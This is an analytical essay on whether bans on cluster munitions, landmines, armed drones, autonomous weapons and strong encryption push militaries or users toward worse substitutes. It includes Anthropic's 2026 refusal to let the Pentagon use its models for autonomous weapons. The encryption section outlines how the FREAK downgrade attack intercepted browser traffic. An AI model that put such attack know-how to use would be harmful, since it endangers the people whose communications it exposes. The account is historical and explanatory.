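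There is some physics behind this. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows only with the cube root of the amount of explosive. If *W* is the weight of explosive, the area a single warhead covers is proportional to *W*^(2/3). Splitting the same explosive into *n* bomblets that do not overlap gives a total area proportional to

*n* × (*W*/*n*)^(2/3) = *n*^(1/3) × *W*^(2/3)

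With 64 bomblets, the area is four times as large. A single warhead would need eight times as much explosive to cover it, because 8^(2/3) is 4. The argument is therefore sound for weapons that work by blast alone. It is less convincing for weapons that throw fragments, since a designer can choose the number of fragments and where they go.

### US policy and the warheads that replaced bomblets

The 2008 policy required that after 2018 US forces use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. Until then, a senior regional commander had to approve the use of any that were less reliable.

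The Army planned to meet the deadline for its guided rockets by replacing the warhead. The older version of the rocket carried 404 bomblets. The new one carries a single warhead of about 90 kilograms that explodes above the ground and sprays some 182,000 small tungsten fragments over the target. It still covers an area but leaves no bomblets behind. Ukraine has fired large numbers of the new rockets at Russian troops.

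Some allies made a simpler change. Britain and Germany replaced unguided rockets, which each carried 644 bomblets in a warhead of about 150 kilograms, with satellite-guided rockets that carry one explosive warhead of about 90 kilograms. The newer rocket lands much closer to its target, so it can do many of the same jobs with a smaller warhead, but it is less useful against troops spread over a field.

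Air-dropped bombs come closer to what the Pentagon predicted. The US Air Force's main cluster bomb weighed a little over 400 kilograms. Its planned replacements included bombs of about 230 and 900 kilograms with iron cases that break into many fragments. The heavier one is the kind of larger single warhead that the Pentagon warned about in its 2008 policy. Nobody has published a comparison of the civilian harm from the cluster bomb and its replacements, and in any case a US policy, not the convention, led to the change.

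In November 2017, the Pentagon cancelled the deadline, which was just over a year away. Patrick Shanahan, then deputy secretary of defense, allowed commanders to approve the older weapons until the military had enough safer ones, and set no date for reaching that point. Newly bought cluster munitions would have to meet the 1% limit or have certain safety features, such as a way for bomblets to disable themselves. The Pentagon said the military did not yet have enough replacements and might need the old stock in a major war. We can't infer much from this shortage about whether the new warheads were worse.

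The war in Ukraine then led to greater use of cluster munitions in place of single-warhead shells, the reverse of the substitution that the ban's opponents had predicted. In July 2023 President Biden agreed to send Ukraine artillery shells filled with bomblets because it was running short of single-warhead shells. He had to waive a US law against exporting cluster munitions that leave more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. The United States had announced at least seven such transfers by October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). The US Army has meanwhile been developing a new shell with nine submunitions, compared with 72 or 88 in the older ones.

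### Unexploded bomblets

Opponents of cluster munitions reply that the American argument leaves out what happens after the attack. Manufacturers have often claimed that under 1% of bomblets fail, but tests are done on firm ground in good conditions, and in war bomblets land in mud, trees and soft soil. Human Rights Watch (2025) cites findings by the aid group Norwegian People's Aid that about 10% of bomblets failed to explode on impact. A quarter of those designed to destroy themselves did not work as intended. During negotiations on the convention, campaigners challenged governments to prove that any cluster munition was accurate and reliable enough, and the final treaty has no exemption for a low failure rate.

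A higher failure rate makes a large difference when each weapon holds many bomblets. The Pentagon said the shells it sent to Ukraine had a failure rate of no more than 2.35%, or fewer than two unexploded bomblets for a shell that carries 72. At a 10% failure rate, the same shell would leave about seven, and one of the old rockets with 644 bomblets would leave about 64.

If one in every hundred of those 64 unexploded bomblets eventually injures somebody, each rocket causes 0.64 casualties after the attack. A ban on the rocket would backfire only if its single-warhead replacement injured at least 0.64 more civilians per rocket on impact. That could happen in a crowded city, where a large blast does the most damage. It is unlikely in open country, because few people are nearby during the attack but farmers will work the land for years afterwards.

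Attacks caused 946 of the 1,063 cluster munition casualties recorded in 2025, and remnants caused the other 117 (Mines Action Canada, 2026). At least 927 of the casualties were in Ukraine (DanChurchAid, *New report*, 2026). The total had grown by nearly 240% in a year, according to MAG (2026), a mine clearance charity. We can't settle the American argument with these figures, because nobody knows how many people single warheads would have injured in the same attacks, but they do make it harder to describe cluster munitions as the less harmful choice. They also understate the harm from remnants, which will go on injuring people in Ukraine for decades. Children were nearly half of those injured or killed by remnants in 2023, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

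Several armies gave up cluster munitions and bought other warheads, so substitution did happen. The claim that this makes war more harmful for civilians has been asserted but not shown. It looks wrong for guided rockets, where the replacements are no larger and leave far less behind, and is unresolved for air-dropped bombs. The countries doing most of the damage have also not joined the convention. Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026) lists Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as recent users, and none of them is a member.

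### Russia's neighbours leave the treaties

Lithuania became the first country to withdraw from the cluster munition convention on 6 March 2025. It cited security concerns, according to Al Mayadeen's *Lithuania exits Cluster Munitions Convention, cites security concerns*. At least 47 countries condemned the decision. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined the convention.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left the Mine Ban Treaty. The three Baltic states' withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states said that the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had "significantly increased" and that they wanted their forces to have "flexibility and freedom of choice" in weapons. Finland's prime minister said that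 the country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to prepare for changes in its security. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have indicated that they will make mines again.

Ukraine told the United Nations in July 2025 that it was suspending its participation in the Mine Ban Treaty until the end of its war with Russia. The treaty does not allow suspension, and a member at war cannot withdraw. The United States had already announced two transfers of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024.

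It is unclear whether these decisions show that the legal substitutes had failed, because the armies concerned had recently seen no need to withdraw. Latvia's forces advised against withdrawal in January 2024, and the commander of Estonia's forces told parliament in December 2024 that the country could defend itself without leaving the treaty, three months before his defence minister recommended leaving. New military assessments may have changed minds. Russian minefields had helped to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023, and Finland completed a review in March 2025 that it did not publish. Governments may also have wanted to signal resolve to Russia and to their own voters, which would be a reason to withdraw even if mines were no better than artillery.

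Either way, the withdrawals are weak evidence for the substitution claim. No minister argued that the treaty had driven the army to weapons more dangerous to civilians. If these countries lay mines, they will probably use them in addition to artillery and remotely fired charges, since a minefield works best when guns cover it. Ending the ban would then increase the danger to civilians, with little reduction elsewhere to offset it. The withdrawals do show that members still wanted mines after more than a decade in the treaty, and that a treaty with an exit clause is weakest when members expect a war.

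### Armed drones and Chinese suppliers

Controls on armed drones began as controls on missiles. In 1987 the United States and six allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. The regime is voluntary and now has 35 members, each of which makes its own export decisions. Members agree to a "strong presumption" of refusing to export any unmanned system that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. They judge smaller systems case by case. The rule treats a large drone like a cruise missile because both fly without a pilot, although a drone is meant to come back.

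The American Reaper drone can carry far more than 500 kilograms. For years the United States sold armed Reapers only to Britain, and it was cautious about selling smaller drones too. China is not a member of the MTCR, and from about 2011 Chinese companies offered armed drones to countries that could not buy American ones. The United States turned down a request from Jordan in 2014, and Jordan bought Chinese CH-4 drones soon afterwards. The United Arab Emirates wanted armed American drones but could get only an unarmed version of the Predator, an older and smaller aircraft than the Reaper. It bought armed Wing Loong drones from China. In 2026 there was a similar worry that buyers would turn to Chinese AI models.

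The political scientists Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann report in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (2020) that 18 countries obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019, and that 11 of them bought from China. *Who's Prone to Drone?*, their statistical study of 1994 to 2019, found that democracies and non-democracies did not differ significantly in their chance of getting armed drones up to 2010. From 2011, non-democracies were significantly more likely to get them, which the researchers attribute mainly to China's entry into the market.

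The figure of 11 out of 18 is not a displacement rate, because calculating one would require knowing how many buyers the United States refused and how many of those then bought from China. Some Chinese customers, such as Myanmar, were under a US arms embargo and would not have got American drones under any version of the MTCR. Others may have chosen Chinese drones because they were cheaper. A Wing Loong II reportedly costs a few million dollars at most, and a Reaper costs many times that. Jordan and the Emirates are better evidence of displacement, because they asked the United States first, were refused or given a restricted offer, and then bought from China.

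The MTCR also explains less than critics sometimes suggest. The CH-4 can carry about 345 kilograms of weapons and the Wing Loong II about 480 kilograms, both under the MTCR's payload limit. If China had been a full member, it could still have sold both after a case-by-case review. The two suppliers differed mainly in how willing their governments were to sell.

### Were the Chinese drones worse?

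Chinese drones could be worse for civilians than American ones if they came with fewer conditions. A 2015 US policy required buyers of armed drones to follow international law, to use force only with a lawful basis, and not to use drones for unlawful surveillance or repression of their own people. It also provided for training and for checks on how buyers used the aircraft. China says that its arms exports should serve self-defence and that it does not interfere in other countries' affairs. There is no public sign that it has rules like the American ones, but it doesn't publish the contracts, so outsiders can't be certain that it imposes no conditions.

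In January 2020 a missile killed 26 unarmed cadets at a military academy in Tripoli, the Libyan capital. A BBC investigation concluded that a Wing Loong II drone had fired the missile, and that only the Emirates, one of the buyers of that model, were operating it in Libya at the time. The Emirates denied breaking the UN arms embargo on Libya. An American drone might have come with terms forbidding such an attack, or with technicians who would have noticed it.

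American conditions have not reliably protected civilians, however. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates bombed Yemen from American-made jets, and a US-made bomb killed dozens of schoolboys on a bus there in 2018. The United States also sold F-16s to Jordan, Iraq and the Emirates while limiting what drones they could buy, so their older substitute for an armed drone was a fighter with bombs of 230 kilograms or more. A Chinese drone usually fires missiles of about 50 kilograms and can watch a target for hours. Each drone strike could therefore be less destructive, but drones may lead to more strikes because they are cheap and risk no pilot.

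Chinese drones also worked less well. Jordan put its CH-4s up for sale in 2019. That same year, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that only one of Iraq's more than ten CH-4s was fully ready to fly, because of maintenance problems. Drones that can't fly can't carry out strikes, so poor quality reduced whatever harm came from the switch.

The United States gradually loosened its rules on exporting armed drones, and its officials gave competition from China as a reason. The 2015 policy allowed sales to more allies. In 2018 the Trump administration let manufacturers sell some armed drones directly to foreign governments, and in 2020 it decided to treat drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour, including the Reaper, as part of the less restricted category. In September 2025 the United States said it would review exports of large drones much as it reviews exports of crewed aircraft.

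If American refusals had been the main reason for Chinese sales, these changes should have brought buyers back, and a few did return. The United States approved a sale of up to 18 drones to the Emirates in late 2020, although the deal then stalled, and a sale of eight to Qatar in 2025. But by then Turkey had overtaken China as an exporter. Turkey had built its own armed drones after failing to buy American ones, so the refusals had helped create a competitor that remained after American policy changed. Turkey belongs to the MTCR, but its best-selling model carries only about 150 kilograms, well below the limit.

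The evidence therefore shows substitution by Jordan and the Emirates, and several other buyers probably substituted too, which makes drones the clearest of the three cases. The claim that this made the world more dangerous is plausible, because buyers got armed drones with less supervision, but it remains unproven. No study compares the civilians killed per strike by Chinese and American drones, or by either kind of drone and the jets that the same air forces would otherwise have flown.

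## The proposed ban on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some of these weapons are decades old. Many warships carry guns that can automatically shoot down incoming missiles, because a sailor might react too slowly. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from around 1990, circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. Even a landmine acts without an operator, though it can't recognise anything. Newer software can pick out vehicles and people on camera, and it runs on chips cheap enough for a small drone.

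Many drones that journalists call autonomous fall outside this definition. Some fly themselves to an area, where an operator picks a target. Others home in on a tank after an operator marks it on a screen. A ban on autonomous weapons would leave both kinds legal, so armies could use them as substitutes.

### What the UN talks have produced

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the idea is to ban systems that do not comply with existing international law and regulate the others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to go further, and since 2021 has called for a ban on all autonomous weapons that target people and on any whose effects are too unpredictable. Its *A Key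 Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) says users "likely will not know who or what will be struck". Neither proposal would outlaw a ship's gun that fires only at missiles.

In September 2026 the convention's 128 members agreed on a definition and some basic principles, as Burkhalter reported in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* By then more than 70 countries had said they were ready to negotiate from the group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. Human Rights Watch, in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), warned that failing to act at the November review conference would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

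The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The convention works by consensus, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported such rules or were open to negotiating them. In place of treaty negotiations, a group of government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding. The Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC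 (2026) said it regretted the outcome.

Supporters could write a treaty outside the convention, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. It would not bind the United States or Russia unless they chose to join.

### Why a ban might cost civilian lives

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, presented the best-known legal case against a ban in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013). The roboticist Ronald Arkin had already made much of the technical case in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). The US government made similar points in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks.

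They assume that armies will attack roughly the same targets whether or not autonomous weapons are legal. Soldiers make mistakes and sometimes commit crimes because they are tired, frightened, angry or short of time. A machine has none of these problems, and one day it may also have better sensors and process information faster. At that point it would hit fewer civilians than a soldier would. They argue that a ban would then leave armies with error-prone soldiers or with weapons that spread damage over a wide area, and more civilians would die.

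Arkin's evidence about soldiers is fairly strong. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about 10% admitted mistreating non-combatants or damaging property unnecessarily, and 17% thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. He also cites the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The crew believed the aircraft was descending to attack them, although the ship's computers showed it climbing.

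But most of this supports automation in general, not weapons that choose their own targets. Better displays might have helped the crew of the warship. Arkin points out that a robot can hold its fire when a car speeds towards a checkpoint, because it doesn't need to protect itself. A robot that a soldier controls from a safe distance can do the same. Automated target selection is only one item on the American paper's list of benefits. The others include munitions that disarm themselves, software that shows commanders where civilians are, and better forecasts of a strike's effects, none of which requires a machine to select a target.

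Arkin's conclusion is more cautious than the ones others draw from his work. He doesn't think today's robots can outperform soldiers, and he has supported a moratorium until they can. Anderson and Waxman object to a permanent ban partly because it would fix the rules before anybody knows how good the technology will become. They would rather have governments develop standards gradually as automation spreads.

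### Which weapon would armies use instead?

Human Rights Watch has compared autonomous weapons with a different alternative in several publications, including *Making the Case* (2016), which it wrote with a Harvard Law School clinic. An army without autonomous weapons could use a drone with the same camera, guidance and warhead, and have a person choose the target, so it would not have to use unguided bombs. If armies did this, a ban would reduce precision only slightly, and the person choosing the target could notice that a man with a rifle is surrendering, or is a farmer.

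Both sides can be right given their own assumptions. Let *a* be the number of civilians harmed per 100 attacks with autonomous weapons, *p* the number with precise weapons under human control, and *q* the number with artillery. Suppose that every attack still takes place after a ban, and that a share *s* of them moves to artillery. The backfire condition then becomes

(1 − *s*) × *p* + *s* × *q* > *a*

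The table uses invented figures of 5 civilians harmed per 100 autonomous attacks and 15 per 100 artillery attacks. The ban backfires wherever the table shows more than 5 civilians harmed.

| Civilians harmed per 100 attacks under human control | All attacks stay under human control | 20% move to artillery | 50% move to artillery | Break-even share for artillery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4.6 | 8.5 | 23% |
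| 4 | 4 | 6.2 | 9.5 | 9% |
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 | 10.5 | None, the ban always backfires |

In the middle row, human operators are slightly better than the machine, yet the ban still backfires once more than 9% of attacks move to artillery. So even a little switching to a crude weapon can outweigh the benefit of human judgment. But Anderson and Waxman's argument requires either a good deal of switching or a machine that is better than an operator with the same camera. They predict that machines will become that good, which may or may not happen.

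### Other objections to autonomous weapons

The formula assumes that a ban doesn't reduce the number of attacks. Opponents of autonomous weapons think it would, because leaders find it easier to go to war when they risk machines instead of soldiers. If a fifth of the attacks would not have happened without autonomous weapons, the 6.2 in the middle row falls to just under 5, and the ban no longer backfires. Anderson and Waxman reply that the same reasoning would count against body armour, or anything else that protects troops, and that it treats soldiers and civilians as hostages to restrain politicians. This moral objection has some force, but it doesn't show that the effect is small. Remotely controlled drones, which a ban would leave in place, would also make it easier for leaders to go to war.

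Machines can also fail in ways that people do not. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen, after the system classified the planes as missiles. The crews could have intervened but had very little time. Thousands of drones running the same software may also all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas a tired soldier's mistakes are limited to that soldier. An average harm rate measured in tests would not reveal this risk if the test conditions differed from the battlefield, much as tests on firm ground underestimated how many bomblets fail to explode.

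*Mind the Gap* (Human Rights Watch, 2015) argued that courts would struggle to convict anyone for an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon. A commander is generally guilty only if he ordered a crime, or failed to stop or punish one that he knew about or should have foreseen, and a programmer may never have intended any unlawful attack. Anderson and Waxman answer that criminal trials of individuals are only one way to enforce the laws of war, and that governments remain responsible for what their weapons do. Neither side shows how much accountability changes the number of civilians killed. If fear of prosecution makes officers more careful, removing that fear would raise *a*, but armies rarely prosecute the operators of ordinary weapons either.

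Some opponents would reject autonomous weapons even if the weapons were more accurate, because they think it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person. The substitution argument doesn't address this objection.

### What happens when jamming cuts the link

Jamming largely determines whether an army can keep a person in control of a weapon. Most small attack drones in Ukraine send video to an operator and receive commands by radio, and both sides jam these signals. The British analysts Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) that 60–80% of Ukraine's drones of this type failed to reach their targets, partly because of jamming.

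Armies have found ways around jamming that still let a person choose the target. In 2024 Russia began using large numbers of drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, and Ukraine followed. Nobody can jam the cable, but it adds weight, limits range and can snag. With other drones, the operator marks a target while the radio link still works, and software then steers the drone over the last stretch. Units also change frequencies, send several drones at one target, or fall back on artillery.

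Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that software guidance raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to about 70–80%, so a unit needs one or two drones where it used to need eight or nine. These are rounded wartime estimates rather than results from a controlled trial, but the gain is so large that armies will be very reluctant to give up this guidance.

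A ban on autonomous weapons would still allow drones that follow a target after jamming cuts the link to the operator, provided that a person picked the target. Bondar's figures suggest that these drones already solve most of the jamming problem, which weakens the case against a ban. The exceptions are attacks where nobody can see the target before the link fails, such as a strike far behind the front on a vehicle that keeps moving. In those cases, the choice may be between an autonomous drone, a less precise weapon and no attack. The ban would also be hard to enforce. If a drone loses sight of the tank it was following and locks on to another vehicle, it has selected a target by itself, and an inspector would find the same camera and chip in a drone that can do this as in one that can't.

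A drone's hit rate measures how often it strikes what it was aimed at, whether or not that was a military target, so a high hit rate doesn't mean that civilians are safe. In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone operators had deliberately attacked civilians in and around Kherson, killing almost 150. The drones' cameras let the operators see whom they were attacking. So *p* can be high even with an accurate weapon under full human control, which is a problem for the reply from Human Rights Watch, which has itself documented these attacks. But this is a weak argument for autonomy, because a commander who wants to kill civilians could also use an autonomous drone to do it.

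One of the few error rates reported for automated target selection comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972*, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Its sources said that a sample check had found errors in about 10% of cases and that officers often spent about 20 seconds approving a target. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

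People approved Lavender's targets and pilots dropped the bombs, so it was not an autonomous weapon. If the report is accurate, automated target selection doesn't guarantee precise force, because the officers said that the army often used unguided bombs against low-ranking suspects. Human approval may also add little judgment when it takes only 20 seconds. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" so that operators do not become rubber stamps. The 20-second approvals that *+972* described would have satisfied that rule.

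None of these figures compares civilian harm with and without automated target selection. A fair comparison would need similar targets in similar places, a reliable count of the civilians hurt, and a record of which attacks the software chose. The 10% error rate, for example, means little without the error rate for analysts who had the same intelligence and more time. The values of *a* and *p* in the table are therefore still guesses.

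### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's other suppliers

In 2026 a company, not a treaty, restricted what the US military could do. The Pentagon had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in the summer of 2025. Of the four companies' models, it used only Anthropic's Claude for classified work, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). The Pentagon then demanded that its suppliers allow any lawful use of their models.

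Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave reliability as his main reason for the second refusal. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the best AI models were not yet reliable enough to power such weapons, and that the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them. He called the partly autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy" and said that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. His position is therefore closer to Arkin's moratorium than to a permanent ban.

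In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which shut the company out of military contracts. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted the government's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

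Meanwhile the Pentagon had turned to other suppliers. In February a source told Axios that xAI had accepted "all lawful use" at any classification level (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026). OpenAI reached an agreement the day after Amodei's statement, and Google reached one in late April. By 1 May eight companies had agreed to provide AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

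| Supplier | Limit on autonomous weapons | Control over safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No use in fully autonomous weapons | Refused to remove its safeguards |
| OpenAI | No independent control of such weapons where law or policy requires human control | Keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards and provides the model only through the cloud |
| Google | No use "without appropriate human oversight and control" | Adjusts safety settings at the government's request |
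| xAI | None reported | Not reported |

The replacements' written terms were looser. Axios, citing the news site The Information, reported that Google's terms were more permissive than OpenAI's. The Next Web quotes a line in Google's contract that the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons without human oversight. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, complained that the company "can't veto usage".

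OpenAI disputes that its terms were looser. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes its contract as having more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. The protection is weaker than that suggests, because the contract bars the model from directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and allows officials to approve autonomous weapons after a review. The clause may forbid nothing for a weapon they have approved. OpenAI says that later changes in policy would not loosen the contract, but the current policy already leaves that gap.

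OpenAI's technical limit is more convincing. The model runs on remote servers, which a drone can't reach once it has lost its radio link, so the model should play no part in the drone's final approach. This limit would not by itself stop someone from using the model to choose targets before launch and loading them into the drone. OpenAI would have to rely on its own monitoring to catch that.

Anthropic was only partly responsible for this switching. The Pentagon had contracts with all four companies before the dispute, and Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser, called the expansion "long overdue" because users benefit from comparing several models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that it was irresponsible to depend on any one partner, and also that Anthropic had not wanted to work in the way the Pentagon wanted. The switch was also incomplete, since the Pentagon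 was still using Anthropic's models in late April.

The new suppliers were direct competitors with models of the same generation, so the military did not return to a cruder tool. If Amodei is right that current models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, OpenAI's and Google's models would be about as dangerous in that role as Claude. If the military switched to them completely, Anthropic's refusal would then have no effect on the danger. Looser safeguards could make the switch more dangerous, but only if the military used the new models for something that Anthropic would have blocked, and none of the reports on these contracts describes such a use. On the day Google confirmed its contract, Bloomberg reported that the company had already dropped out of a Pentagon drone-swarm contest.

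One company's refusal restrains a buyer only as long as competing suppliers refuse too. OpenAI and Google say they share Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons without human oversight, yet each signed a contract that restricts the government less. A law could impose the same limit on every supplier, but in April 2026 Congress was far from passing one.

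## Export limits on encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s American companies could sell encryption of any strength at home, but the US government made them weaken most of what they sold abroad. The government chose the substitute in this case, while vapers and opioid users had to find their own.

### What the United States restricted

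US law classed encryption as a munition, so a company needed the State Department's approval to export it. Approval could take weeks or months, and the company had to name the final customer, which was difficult when shops resold the product. In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, agreed to a faster route for mass-market software. To qualify, a program had to use one of two approved methods and a secret key of no more than 40 bits. Public keys, which two computers use to agree on a secret key, were limited to 512 bits. Banks could buy stronger encryption for financial transactions, and American firms could usually get a licence to use it in their own foreign offices.

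The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study Congress requested, gives two reasons for the limits. Officials wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption, though they accepted that they could not stop it for good. Licensing also showed them what companies were developing and let them influence it. The study found no technical basis for the 40-bit limit, which was probably a political compromise.

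The government later loosened the rules in steps. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes a general relaxation of the limits on 56-bit products in 1998. In September 1999 the government announced that companies could export products with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review. It issued the new rules in January 2000.

### How much easier a 40-bit key is to search

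An attacker can break a message by trying every possible key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so there are 2⁴⁰ keys of 40 bits, or about 1.1 trillion. The version of Netscape's web browser sold in American shops used 128-bit keys by default. The number of those is larger by a factor of

2¹²⁸ / 2⁴⁰ = 2⁸⁸ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶

In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message that Netscape's browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key. It took him eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did it in the same time with one $83,000 computer. That machine tested about 830,000 keys a second, so it would have needed 15 days to try every 40-bit key. The table compares it with an imaginary machine that can try them all in one second.

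| Key length | Number of keys, relative to 40 bits | Time on the student's computer | Time on the imaginary machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1 | 15 days | 1 second |
| 56 bits | 65,536 | 2,700 years | 18 hours |
| 64 bits | 17 million | 700,000 years | 6 months |
| 128 bits | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ years | 10¹⁹ years |

The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old, so nobody will ever search all the 128-bit keys this way.

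A public key must be much longer than a secret key to give the same protection, because an attacker doesn't have to try every possibility. In the common RSA system, the public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who can find those primes has broken it. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, treat a public key of about 650 bits as equivalent to a secret key of 64 bits, so a 512-bit public key is weaker than a 64-bit secret key.

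### One version for everyone

The rules did not restrict encryption inside the United States, but many Americans got weak encryption anyway. Netscape's free download used only 40-bit keys, because people abroad could download it too. The National Research Council reported that this version was much more common in the United States than the stronger boxed version, because it was much easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the Council expected that many would not.

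Companies had good reasons to avoid making two versions. About half of their sales were abroad, and although a second version cost little to write, they would have had to market and support both. Foreign customers would also have known that their version was weaker than the domestic one. Diffie and Landau argue that the government came to use export controls at least as much for their effect at home as abroad. Both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that stood to gain from looser rules. The government's motive is hard to prove, but there is little doubt about the effect on American users, since the Council's panel, which included many former officials, found the same effect.

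### Why the weak mode outlived the rule

Browsers and web servers encrypt their traffic with a protocol that Netscape introduced as SSL and that was later renamed TLS. When they connect, the browser sends a list of the encryption methods it supports and the server picks one. To comply with the export rules, SSL's designers added weak "export" methods to the options. A foreign browser with only weak encryption could then connect to an American server, while two programs that supported strong encryption would use it.

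In January 2000, more than 40% of sites outside the United States offered only weak encryption, according to Netcraft's *Most sites ready for SSL progress*. A browser without the export methods could not have made an encrypted connection to those sites. In a later survey, Netcraft found that only about 0.2% of sites were limited to weak encryption, so by then almost nobody needed the export methods.

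There was still no pressing reason to remove the weak export option. It seemed harmless if unused, because two modern programs would choose a strong method anyway. Adrian (2016), in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, notes that the conventional advice to server operators was to support every method for compatibility. Kotzias, Razaghpanah and colleagues (2018), in *Coming of Age*, found that browsers, too, are slow to drop old methods, though they adopt new ones quickly. The study also found a good deal of other software that offered unsafe methods, probably by oversight.

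### FREAK and Logjam

In March 2015 Benjamin Beurdouche and colleagues at INRIA, Microsoft Research and IMDEA announced a flaw called FREAK, short for "factoring RSA export keys". *Attack of the week* (2015), a blog post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains how it worked. Most modern browsers no longer requested export encryption, but a bug made some of them, including Apple's Safari and browsers on Android phones, accept a weak key anyway. An attacker who controlled part of the network, such as a Wi-Fi hotspot, could alter the browser's request so that the server sent a weak key. After breaking that key, the attacker could read and change everything sent between the browser and the server.

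Breaking a weak key took about seven and a half hours and $104 of rented computing. Many servers created one such key at startup and used it until they restarted, so an attacker could break it once and then intercept many visitors' connections.

Of 14 million servers with certificates that browsers trust, 36.7% still accepted the export mode. They included the public websites of the NSA, the White House and the IRS, and the FBI's page for tips. A connection to one of these servers was at risk only if the browser had the bug. Adrian reports that in a test of visitors to a website about FREAK, about 18% of 1.2 million page loads came from vulnerable software. The sample was not representative, and browser makers were already releasing fixes.

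Logjam, which another team disclosed later in 2015, was a flaw in the design of TLS that affected Diffie-Hellman, a different way for two computers to agree on a secret key. The server signs the numbers it sends, but the signature doesn't cover which mode the server chose, so even a browser with no bugs could mistake export-strength numbers for ordinary ones. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues estimated in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2019) that 8.4% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular domains were vulnerable. Among all servers with trusted certificates the figure was 3.4%, although they also reported that 4.9% supported the weak mode.

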